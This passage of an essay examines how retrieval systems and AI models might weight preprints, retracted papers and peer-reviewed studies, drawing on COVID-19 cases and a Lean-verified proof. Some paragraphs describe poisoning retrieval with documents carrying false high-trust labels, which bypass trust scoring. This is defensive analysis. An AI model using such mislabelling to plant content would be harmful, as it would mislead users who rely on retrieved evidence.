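The table has no row for preprints or for retracted papers. A retracted article still counts as peer-reviewed, so with a similarity of 0.70 it scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. If the system classes a sound preprint as "unknown", the preprint scores only 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, even with a similarity of 0.90. No unknown document can score above 0.35, and any reviewed paper with a similarity of at least 0.37 beats that. The weights are meant to adjust the ranking, but they almost filter preprints out.

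A better table would include retraction status, the preprint's age and its field. The weights could be proportional to how often each kind of paper is right. In the invented example from earlier, claims were true in 50% of accepted papers, 40% of preprints that no journal had yet decided on, and 31% of preprints that journals had considered but not accepted. If accepted papers keep their weight of 0.95, new preprints get 0.95 × 40/50 = 0.76 and the last group gets 0.95 × 31/50 = 0.59. An old preprint in medicine probably belongs in the last group, but one in a part of mathematics where authors rarely submit to journals should keep the weight of 0.76. A paper retracted for fabrication gets no weight as evidence.

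| Document | Similarity | Score with the original weights | Score with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed article in good standing | 0.75 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Article retracted for fabrication | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0 |
| New preprint | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.684 |
| Four-year-old preprint, medicine | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.531 |
| Four-year-old preprint, mathematics | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.684 |

The reviewed article still ranks first, but the preprints now rank high enough to be included in the model's input. A retracted paper should get zero weight only when the system is looking for evidence. If a user asks about the retracted paper itself, the system needs to fetch it along with the retraction notice. The weight should also depend on the reason for the retraction, since a paper retracted over an authorship dispute could keep its full weight.

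Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add the two scores instead of multiplying them:

score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

Here α sets how much trust counts. If the original weights serve as trust scores, the preprint ranks above the retracted article whenever α is below 0.25, whereas with multiplication it never does. However, adding also gives trusted documents points when they are off topic. With α at 0.5, a reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.30 ties with the preprint at 0.625.

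Some systems also adjust the weights as they run. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried this using feedback based on the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have. After ten questions, the weight for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, while the weight for "unknown" sources stayed at 0.35 because the system doesn't update types that never reach the top five. A reliable source that starts with a low weight may therefore never gain a higher one.

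### When the label is false

Any tier system depends on correct labels. A misleading text with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36 as user-generated content, but 0.855 if mislabelled as peer-reviewed. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents with false high-tier labels were harder to keep out, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the weights could bypass the penalty with false labels.

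Combining the label with other checks doesn't necessarily help. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence against planted documents that calculates trust as follows:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency with other documents + 0.20 × relevance

The source score is 1 for a curated source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one tagged as poisoned. The system drops any document with a trust score below 0.35. Relevance counts least toward the trust score because an attacker will have written the document to seem relevant. A document from a curated source scores at least 0.45, so the system never drops it, even if it contradicts everything else. This protects sound but unusual findings, but it also protects a planted document falsely labeled as curated, because the other two checks can't outweigh the source score.

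Predatory and hijacked journals already supply false labels, even without an attack on the retrieval system. A system that takes the label from the publisher's website would rate these journals' papers 0.95. Designers can reduce this risk by taking the label from an independent record, such as an index that has vetted the journal.

### Tiers based on study design

Medicine has long ranked evidence by how researchers obtained it, and several systems use these rankings instead of publication status. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), which assesses evidence for psychiatry, puts a well-conducted randomised trial at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, with controlled studies and patient series in between. It uses journal metrics only as background. A randomised trial posted as a preprint could therefore outrank an expert's opinion in a famous journal, which seems right when the question is whether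 a treatment works.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, start with a score from 1 to 7 for the type of publication and add up to one point for a recent date. A language model then assesses the study's methods, such as randomisation and blinding, which completes the reliability score. The system also estimates how well the study's patients and treatment match the user's case, and calculates:

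score = reliability² × match

Because of the square, a study with twice the reliability can outrank one that matches the user's case more than three times as well.

On multiple-choice medical questions, this method improved accuracy by up to 11.4 percentage points over choosing documents by similarity. The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whose accuracy rose from 32.6% to 44.0%. But the model got 38.7% right with no documents, so slightly more than half of that gain came from recovering accuracy that similarity-based retrieval had lost. For the four small models on these questions, the method beat using no documents by 2.4 to 5.3 points. With 300 questions, some of that could be chance.

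Before ranking, META-RAG also removes studies that disagree too much with the others, unless their reliability score is high enough. This removes some poor studies, but it can also remove an early study that correctly contradicts the accepted view. This filter would be especially risky in a field where most papers repeat one claim, as with β amyloid in muscle disease.

It is still an open problem who should set the weights for each study type. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) notes that the designers of an earlier medical system chose by hand the rule for converting the evidence hierarchy into confidence levels, and that no existing system learned these weights in a principled way. The hierarchy also can't reveal fabrication. An invented randomised trial gets the top score for its design, so the system still needs to check for retractions.

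### Reliability estimated from agreement

Fixed tiers give every journal in a class the same weight, however good or bad its record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Their system, RA-RAG, puts a set of test questions to each source separately and proceeds as follows:

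1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Calculate how often each source gave the chosen answer, ignoring questions it couldn't answer.
4. Give the sources that agreed more often a higher weight, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

A source's new weight is N × agreement − 1, where N is the number of sources and agreement is the source's estimated reliability. In one example with six sources, a user asks when a television series will return. Two sources give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. A simple vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The source for 2017 has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

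Hwang and colleagues tested the system mainly on artificial sources whose reliability they had set. It did about as well as a version given the true reliability values. With 1,000 sources available, consulting only the four most reliable ones that had relevant documents gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for consulting all of them, and used 99% less text.

Hwang and colleagues then tried the reliability estimates on real statements by two politicians and a social media account, using Google News to check them. The system estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's statements were true, compared with the fact-checkers' 16.5%. It estimated 54% for the second politician, compared with their 61%, and 66% for the account, compared with their 74%. These claims had plenty of news coverage. The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is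 little to compare a claim with. Most research questions fall into this category.

A deeper problem is that sources may agree because they copied one another. In the literature on β amyloid, RA-RAG would raise the weight of the papers that repeated the claim and lower the weight of the laboratories whose data contradicted it. RA-RAG could still work if designers first grouped papers by the origin of their data, but then many questions would have too few independent sources for a vote.

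Li and Chen start from similar information but add human feedback. Their system links documents that support or contradict each other, and users mark a few as reliable or unreliable. The system then chooses trust scores so that documents that support each other have similar scores and the scores of two contradictory documents add up to about 1. If users have marked a document as reliable and its score is 0.9, the score of a document that contradicts it moves towards 0.1. Feedback on one document spreads through the links to others, and its effect weakens with distance.

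This improved both retrieval and answers in tests on general-knowledge questions, half of which came with invented documents that gave wrong answers. Two of the three question sets had no record of where the documents came from, so Li and Chen put true documents in some simulated sources and false ones in others. A single piece of feedback could then lower trust in a whole batch of false documents. Real journals publish sound and unsound papers together, so feedback on one paper is much weaker evidence about another from the same journal.

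### Labels for the model

A system can also pass every document to the language model with a label for how credible it is. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They labeled each document high, medium or low based on its relevance, age and source, and the label could be no higher than the weakest of the three allowed. A highly relevant article from an unreliable website therefore got a low label.

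At the time, models that hadn't been trained to use these labels used them erratically. On questions where at least half of the documents were fake news, ChatGPT's accuracy was 23% with plain retrieval and 41% with labels, but simply reordering the documents gave 43%. For Llama 2 70B, a large open model, the labels lowered accuracy from 43% to 28%. Pan and colleagues then trained smaller models on about 15,000 examples whose explanations took the labels into account. One, based on the open model Mistral 7B, reached 61%, compared with 32% for a version given the same labels without this training.

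The training labels described only how relevant each document was, yet the models also learned to use labels about the source. This suggests that developers can teach a model to follow labels without teaching it the facts behind every label. These models are long out of date, so their scores matter less than the general finding that a model may need training to use a label in the prompt.

Unlike ranking, labeling keeps every source visible. The assistant can tell the user that the best-fitting study is a new preprint, or that a journal has retracted a well-known one. A three-level label is too crude for this, because "low" could mean old, off topic or fabricated, and an assistant should treat these differently. A label such as "preprint, posted May 2026, no journal version found" is specific enough to repeat to the user.

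### Auditing a study's methods

The last option is to examine the documents themselves after retrieving them. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to run up to 11 checks on each study, such as whether participant numbers are consistent, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the analysis allowed for other causes. A study gets 1 for each check it passes, 0.5 if the model is unsure and 0 for each failure. Its quality score is the average over the checks that apply to it.

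The system then reduces the weight of any paper whose text closely resembles that of papers it has already counted:

contribution = quality × (1 − overlap)

Finally, it adds up the contributions of the papers that support the claim (S), refute it (R) or do neither (N), and combines them:

log-odds = log((S + λ) / (R + λ)) − α × log(1 + N)

Mohole and colleagues set λ and α by testing different values on other claims. Suppose λ is 0.1 and there are no neutral papers. One supporting paper has a quality of 0.8 and no overlap, so it contributes 0.8. A second has a quality of 0.6, but half of its text overlaps with the first, so it contributes 0.3. One opposing paper contributes 0.9. The odds are (1.1 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 1.2, which gives a score of 55%. The system accepts a claim only if its score passes a threshold, which ranges from 50% to 95% and is higher for bolder claims.

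The formula makes better use of quality when papers disagree than when they don't. With the same λ, a single unopposed supporting paper gives a score of 91% if its quality is 0.9, and still gives 80% if its quality is only 0.3. The overlap penalty is also imperfect because it compares wording. It catches a copied passage but can miss a paraphrase, and may penalise two independent teams that describe their methods in the same standard phrases.

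Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 medical claims, mostly false, drawn from retracted papers. They varied the evidence from the retracted papers alone to only refutations and later research. As the evidence improved, VERIRAG's F1 score, averaged over true and false claims, rose from 0.53 to 0.65. It beat the next-best system by 10 to 14 points each time. But only about one claim in 21 was true, so a program that called every claim false would have scored about 0.49. Most of the competing systems scored below that, which means much of VERIRAG's lead came from being less willing to accept claims. With only about five true claims, it's hard to tell how often VERIRAG would reject good research.

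Individual cases raise the same concern. VERIRAG correctly rejected a claim about rat lungs because the paper lacked a sample size calculation, an account of missing data and a check for outliers, but many sound papers lack these too. It also accepted a claim that low oxygen caused inflammation in all types of arterial plaque, because the text described the figure that way. VERIRAG reads only text, so it could not detect that the figure showed no significant effect in early plaques.

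Unlike source tiers, an audit of methods can find weaknesses in a particular paper, whether it is a preprint or a journal article. But the audit depends on what the authors chose to report, and a fabricated study can report everything correctly. For the retracted papers in this test, looking up the DOI would have been quicker and more reliable than any of the 11 checks.

### How research tools rank papers

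Commercial research tools use simpler methods than most of these experiments and rely heavily on citations and journals. According to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, Consensus finds papers by meaning and keywords, and ranks them by citation count, recency and journal impact. Singapore Management University Libraries explain that when Consensus reports how many studies support a "yes" answer to a question, it also shows their average age, citation count and journal tier, and how many were randomised trials. Journal impact is itself a measure of citations, so a paper in a famous journal can get credit for citations twice, while a new preprint gets almost no credit from either measure.

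Keenious, another research search tool, takes a milder approach to peer review. It boosts papers from journals and publishers in the Norwegian Scientific Index, a national list of reviewed outlets, and gives a larger boost to those in the list's upper level. Other papers get "no boost, but no penalty either". Boosting some papers still pushes the others down the ranking, so the effect on preprints depends on the size of the boost. Keenious also compares each paper's citations with those of other papers from the same field and year, which is fairer to small fields and new work than a raw count.

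Elicit leaves more of the choice to its users. In 2022 its makers warned that it "summarizes the findings of a bad study just like" those of a good one (Ought, 2022). It now searches about 138 million papers, and users can filter the results by year, journal quality and study type, according to Elicit's help centre. When Elicit introduced the journal filter, it said the filter uses SCImago's ranking, which measures a journal's prestige by its citations. By default, the filter includes journals that SCImago doesn't rank. Moving the filter's slider removes those journals, and probably preprints too.

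ResearchRabbit, a tool for exploring related papers, has a similar journal filter and a separate retraction filter. Users can choose to see only retracted papers or only papers without a retraction, but the retraction filter is off by default, so a search could return retracted papers. Restricting the search to top journals could remove the preprints and still leave retracted papers in the results.

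## Discounting early findings without suppressing them

The COVID-19 pandemic is a good test of how an assistant should treat early findings, because in 2020 and 2021 doctors and patients had to choose treatments using studies that were sometimes only days old. A search tool that drops every preprint does little harm in a slow-moving field, but it can do more when research moves that fast.

### Three studies from the pandemic

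RECOVERY, a large British trial, randomly assigned hospital patients with COVID-19 to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. On 16 June 2020 its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a common steroid, had helped patients who needed breathing support (Lester, Sahin and Pasyar, *The use of dexamethasone in the treatment of COVID-19*, 2020). On 22 June they posted a preprint on medRxiv, *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2020). The *New England Journal of Medicine* published its version in July, and the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service gives the journal's figures in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*.

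| Breathing support | Died within 28 days, preprint (dexamethasone / usual care) | Died within 28 days, journal (dexamethasone / usual care) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.0% / 40.7% | 29.3% / 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 21.5% / 25.0% | 23.3% / 26.2% |
| None | 17.0% / 13.2% | 17.8% / 14.0% |

The numbers moved slightly and the conclusion stayed the same, as usually happens between a preprint and its journal version.

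The best-known study of hydroxychloroquine that spring had passed peer review. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, using a database owned by the company Surgisphere. The analysis linked hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine to more deaths and more heart rhythm problems. *COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) gives the dates of what followed. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial the day after publication. More than 100 researchers wrote to the journal on 28 May, *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern on 2 June, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 5 June.

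Anyone with access to public statistics could have raised some of the letter's ten objections. *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson, Adler and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the paper reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Its African figures implied that 40% of the continent's COVID-19 deaths had occurred in Surgisphere's hospitals, all with sophisticated heart monitoring. The journal first published a correction, but Watson told The BMJ's *Covid-19* that it dealt with only one of the ten points. Surgisphere then refused to give outside auditors the full dataset. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

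The same database provided the data for a paper on heart disease and COVID-19 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which its authors also retracted, according to SPS's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*. It also provided the data for an April 2020 preprint in which ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, appeared to cut the death rate from 18.6% to 0.7%, as *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* recounts. An assistant that checked where the three papers got their data would have found that it all came from one company.

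Another ivermectin preprint had more influence. Ahmed Elgazzar and five co-authors posted it on the server Research Square on 13 November 2020, describing a trial in 600 people. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) calculated that patients on ivermectin had a 92% lower risk of death in this study. In trials at low risk of bias, the risk was 4% lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

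In July 2021, Grftr News's *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* reported that the study's data file contained groups of near-identical patients, who made up about half of the recorded deaths. Several patients' records shared the misspelling "coguh". The study's authors had not replied to questions when the article appeared. Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July, eight months after posting it, because of evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

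By then about 30 other studies had cited it. According to Retraction Watch's *ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021), one was a meta-analysis in a peer-reviewed journal, which its authors agreed to retract and revise. In August, a month after the preprint was withdrawn, Cruciani, Pati and colleagues submitted another meta-analysis that included it. They explain in *Correction* (2021) that they hadn't known about the withdrawal. When they removed the preprint's data, ivermectin no longer had a significant effect on deaths among severely ill patients.

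### What each policy would have told a user

| Question and date | Strict filter | Content only | Graded weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does dexamethasone help? 23 June 2020 | No reviewed trial has shown that it does | Yes, for patients on oxygen or a ventilator | Very probably, for those patients, though the report is a day-old preprint |
| Is hydroxychloroquine dangerous? 23 May 2020 | Yes, a study of 96,000 patients found more deaths | Perhaps, but the paper names no hospitals and some figures look wrong | Possibly, but nobody outside the company has checked the data |
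| Does ivermectin prevent deaths? January 2021 | No good reviewed evidence | Doubtful, because key details are missing | Unconfirmed, and the claimed effect is implausibly large |

The strict filter excludes the dexamethasone result for about a month. By the preprint's figures, 117 more of every 1,000 patients on ventilators would die without the drug. The filter gives a good answer on ivermectin in January 2021, but it would later have admitted the peer-reviewed meta-analyses that included data from the ivermectin preprint.

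Judging a paper by its content works well in all three cases if the reader is skilled enough. The Australian figures looked wrong only to someone who compared them with government reports. The ivermectin preprint's introduction referred to "extreme intense respiratory syndrome", an odd synonym of the kind that paraphrasing software produces, and some of its standard deviations were impossible for the ranges given. South African health officials judged the study to be at high risk of bias in January 2021, but nobody reported the copied patients until July. An assistant can't rely on its language model to do better, since Pradhan and Goley found that models often fail to detect impossible statistics when they combine sources.

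With graded weighting, the quality of the study matters far more than the lack of peer review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing drug has a 10% chance of reducing COVID-19 deaths, and that a result as clear as RECOVERY's is 50 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The result raises the probability to 85%. Applying the earlier ratio of 0.96 for a new, unreviewed preprint lowers that to 84%.

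The *Lancet* retraction only removed one reason to think hydroxychloroquine was dangerous, though a user might have concluded from it that the drug worked after all. On the same day, the RECOVERY trial's investigators reported that the drug had not reduced deaths.

People remember these studies for turning out very well or very badly, so the studies can't show how often each policy gives the right answer. Even the dexamethasone result has less independent support than its fame suggests. The WHO recommended steroids for severe cases in September 2020, but *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other trials found no difference in deaths and that the pooled benefit depends strongly on RECOVERY. Researchers stopped other steroid trials once RECOVERY's results were out. Acting early on a finding can therefore end the research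 that would have confirmed or corrected it.

### When a check replaces review

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and there was no paper to review. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one was right, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

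In a formal proof, a computer has checked every step down to the rules of logic, in the definition of Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. That still leaves room for mistakes around the proof. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

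1. **Does the formal statement match the theorem?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

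Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false unless its author excludes zero. He also found that of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. An assistant that treated the presence of Lean code as a mark of quality would have trusted all 290 equally.

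The question about bugs was also practical, because AI models had become very good at finding faults in Lean's own checker during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing one of the verified checkers in response.

Suppose one in 1,000 claimed proofs of the hypothesis is correct, and these checks together would pass a false proof once in a million times. Passing them raises the probability that a proof is correct from 0.1% to 99.9%. Acceptance by a very demanding journal, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would alone raise it only to 2%. An assistant with a strict filter would still tell users the problem is open.

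On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version, written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within about eight hours. Both proofs were unreviewed, so a label based only on review status would have been the same for each.

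Peer review did contribute something here, since Loeffler and Stoll had described their formal statement of the hypothesis in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year earlier. Certification doesn't help anyone understand the proof, however. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result with his own computer checks, then began a guide for human readers that had reached 265 pages and still relied on the Lean code for its central steps. If an assistant explains the proof in words, the certificate doesn't cover the explanation. Torres describes a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that makes this point about another AI result, whose Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

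### Fields that run on preprints

Most sciences have no equivalent of the Lean proof checker, and in some of them researchers rarely wait for journals. In machine learning, an assistant that used only reviewed papers would often describe systems that nobody uses any more. Queen and Zou's retests showed how quickly findings about such systems can go out of date. The reports that developers publish with new models often never go to a journal.

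The lack of a reviewed version is also weak evidence in this field, because a rejected paper looks the same on arXiv as one that was never submitted for review.

Evidence other than peer review is easier to get in machine learning than in medicine. If the researchers have released their code and the model is still available, another team can repeat the experiment in days, and an assistant may be able to rerun part of it. The assistant can also report which versions of a model the researchers tested and when, and whether the company that sells the model ran the test. When the claim is that one model makes fewer errors than another, those details are more useful to a user than the word "unreviewed".

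### When a finding is good enough to act on

A user often wants to know what to do, and a probability doesn't settle that. Medicine's standard answer is the treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes it as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the decision whether to act.

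Let p be the probability that a treatment works. Let B be how much better off patients are with it if it works, and H how much worse off they are with it if it doesn't. Treating is better on average when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the rule:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a treatment has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it saves 35 lives per 1,000 patients, the figure in the dexamethasone preprint for patients on oxygen. If it doesn't work, a cheap, familiar drug causes 5 deaths per 1,000 patients and a risky one causes 65. These harm figures are invented.

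| | Familiar drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, H / (H + B) | 5/40 = 12.5% | 65/100 = 65% |
| Expected lives saved per 1,000 at p = 40% | 0.4 × 35 − 0.6 × 5 = 11 | 0.4 × 35 − 0.6 × 65 = −25 |
| Decision | Treat | Don't treat |

The evidence is the same in both columns. A discount for missing review would rarely change the first decision, because even a known rejection lowers the probability only from 40% to 31% in the earlier example, still well above the 12.5% threshold. For the risky drug, doctors would need another independent study with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 to reach its threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the same contrast in ordinary practice, where doctors may treat suspected malaria at a low probability but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

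Even a cheap, familiar drug can be risky. Hydroxychloroquine can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the rush to buy it caused shortages for people with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. An estimate of harm should therefore include harm to other people and the loss of any better treatment the patient could have had. The benefit also depends on the patient. In the RECOVERY trial, among patients who needed no breathing support, a higher proportion died on dexamethasone than on usual care. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat such patients with the drug.

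The formula compares only two options, and a third is often better. In March 2020 the UK's drug regulator advised using hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 only in clinical trials. Those trials gave some patients access to the drug and produced the evidence that it didn't work.

An assistant can discount a finding heavily when giving advice and still tell the user about it, because mentioning a finding can require less confidence than acting on it. Telling a doctor about a new preprint on a drug does little harm if the finding is false, so it can be worthwhile even when the probability that the finding is true is far too low to justify prescribing the drug.

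### Rules already in use

Wikipedia sets a stricter standard than peer review. Its guideline on medical sources requires biomedical information to rest on "reliable, third-party published secondary sources", ideally review articles. Wiki Education's *poor medical sources* advises students who edit the site to avoid nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews, even papers by top researchers. In July 2020, an editor who followed this advice would have waited for a review or a guideline instead of citing RECOVERY's own article.

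Waiting for a review suits an encyclopedia better than a doctor with a patient on a ventilator. It also doesn't keep out bad data, since a review that pooled the ivermectin preprint would have qualified. Wiki Education lists MDPI as a predatory publisher, yet an MDPI journal published the correction in which Cruciani and colleagues openly redid their analysis.

Cochrane allows preprints in its reviews of medical evidence. Under a 2021 policy, its reviewers leave out retracted studies and hold back any study whose trustworthiness is in serious doubt, even if no journal has acted. After the ivermectin affair, researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* proposed a stricter rule, Scimex reports, under which reviewers would pool a trial only if they could see data on each patient. This rule would have exposed the copied patients much sooner, but it would also exclude honest trials whose investigators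 can't or won't share such data.

medRxiv puts a notice on its preprints. The notice on the preprint by Horby and colleagues described the research as unreviewed and added that it "should not be used to guide clinical practice". Every preprint on the server gets much the same warning, so it can't help a reader tell a randomised trial of 6,425 patients from a weak study. It also gives the same advice about action whatever the likely harm and benefit. SPS's *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* was more useful to doctors, because it gave the death rates for each group along with a note that nobody had yet formally reviewed the report.

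AI developers have written more general rules. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their confidence, to share relevant information by default, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI roughly ranks outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

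OpenAI's ranking would have placed a cautious answer about dexamethasone above silence, and a cautious endorsement of ivermectin below it. The assistant doesn't know in advance whether an early finding will hold up, so it needs to estimate how likely the finding is to be true. It can also report the finding without endorsing it. For example, the sentence "an unreviewed preprint reports fewer deaths" is accurate even if the finding is false.

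### A procedure for one preprint

An assistant could handle an early finding as follows:

1. **Retrieve** the studies that bear on the question, whatever their status, and any published criticism of them.
2. **Label** each study with its type, date and status, such as "randomised trial, preprint posted 22 June 2020, no journal version found".
3. **Check for later versions and retractions** at the time of answering, for the preprint and for any journal version. This step would have warned Cruciani and colleagues about the ivermectin preprint.
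4. **Seek independent support** from teams that collected their own data. Where a computer can check the claim, look for that check.
5. **State the confidence** and its main reason, then apply the threshold if the user has a decision to make.

For a user who asked on 23 June 2020 whether dexamethasone helps people with COVID-19, the procedure might produce this answer:

> Dexamethasone probably helps hospital patients who need oxygen or a ventilator. In a British trial of 6,425 patients called RECOVERY, 29% of those on ventilators died within 28 days if they received the drug, compared with 41% of those who had usual care. For patients on oxygen alone, the figures were 22% and 25%. Patients who needed neither did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them. The result comes from a preprint posted yesterday, which no journal has reviewed, and no other large trial has confirmed it yet. But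 the trial was large and assigned patients at random, and doctors know this drug's side effects well, so it is reasonable for hospital doctors to consider it now, though it is not a treatment to take at home.

An assistant should give reasons for its reservations about an early finding and address the most likely misuse. An answer about the ivermectin preprint in January 2021 should start by advising against taking the drug for COVID-19 outside a trial. It could then explain that the most favourable study is unreviewed, leaves out important details and claims a far larger effect than other trials have found.

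### Readers who skip the caveat

Some readers will remember a finding without the warning that came with it. Politicians and campaigners promoted the ivermectin preprint even though it never passed peer review. Grftr News quotes the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz as saying that doctors used it to justify treating "hundreds of thousands, if not millions of patients".

Suppose 100,000 people read an answer about each of the two drugs in the earlier table, and 2% of them ignore the caveats and get treated. On average, the familiar drug would save 22 lives among those 2,000 people, while the risky drug would lead to 50 extra deaths. A forgotten caveat does most damage when the evidence falls well short of the threshold and people can get the drug without a doctor. In such cases, the assistant should put its advice before the finding and leave out the most striking number. If the user hasn't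 asked about the finding, it may be better not to mention it.

A stronger objection is that false early claims do harm that no later correction can undo. In March 2020 a small French study without randomised controls suggested that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus in patients. Within days, President Trump called the drug a "game changer". Singh and Ravinetto describe hoarding, shortages and deaths. By the time the US regulator revoked the drug's emergency authorisation on 15 June, the government had distributed 31 million tablets and had another 63 million in stock.

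But a strict filter would not have excluded this study, because a journal published it within days of the announcement. An assistant that examined the study's design would have been more likely to resist the enthusiasm. It could also have counted the shortages as part of the harm. Doing so matters more for an assistant than for a single doctor, because an assistant may give the same advice to millions of people at once.

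These probabilities are guesses, but many decisions don't need precise ones. For the two drugs in the table, any probability between 13% and 64% leads to the same pair of decisions. When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the assistant should say so and explain what further evidence would settle the question.
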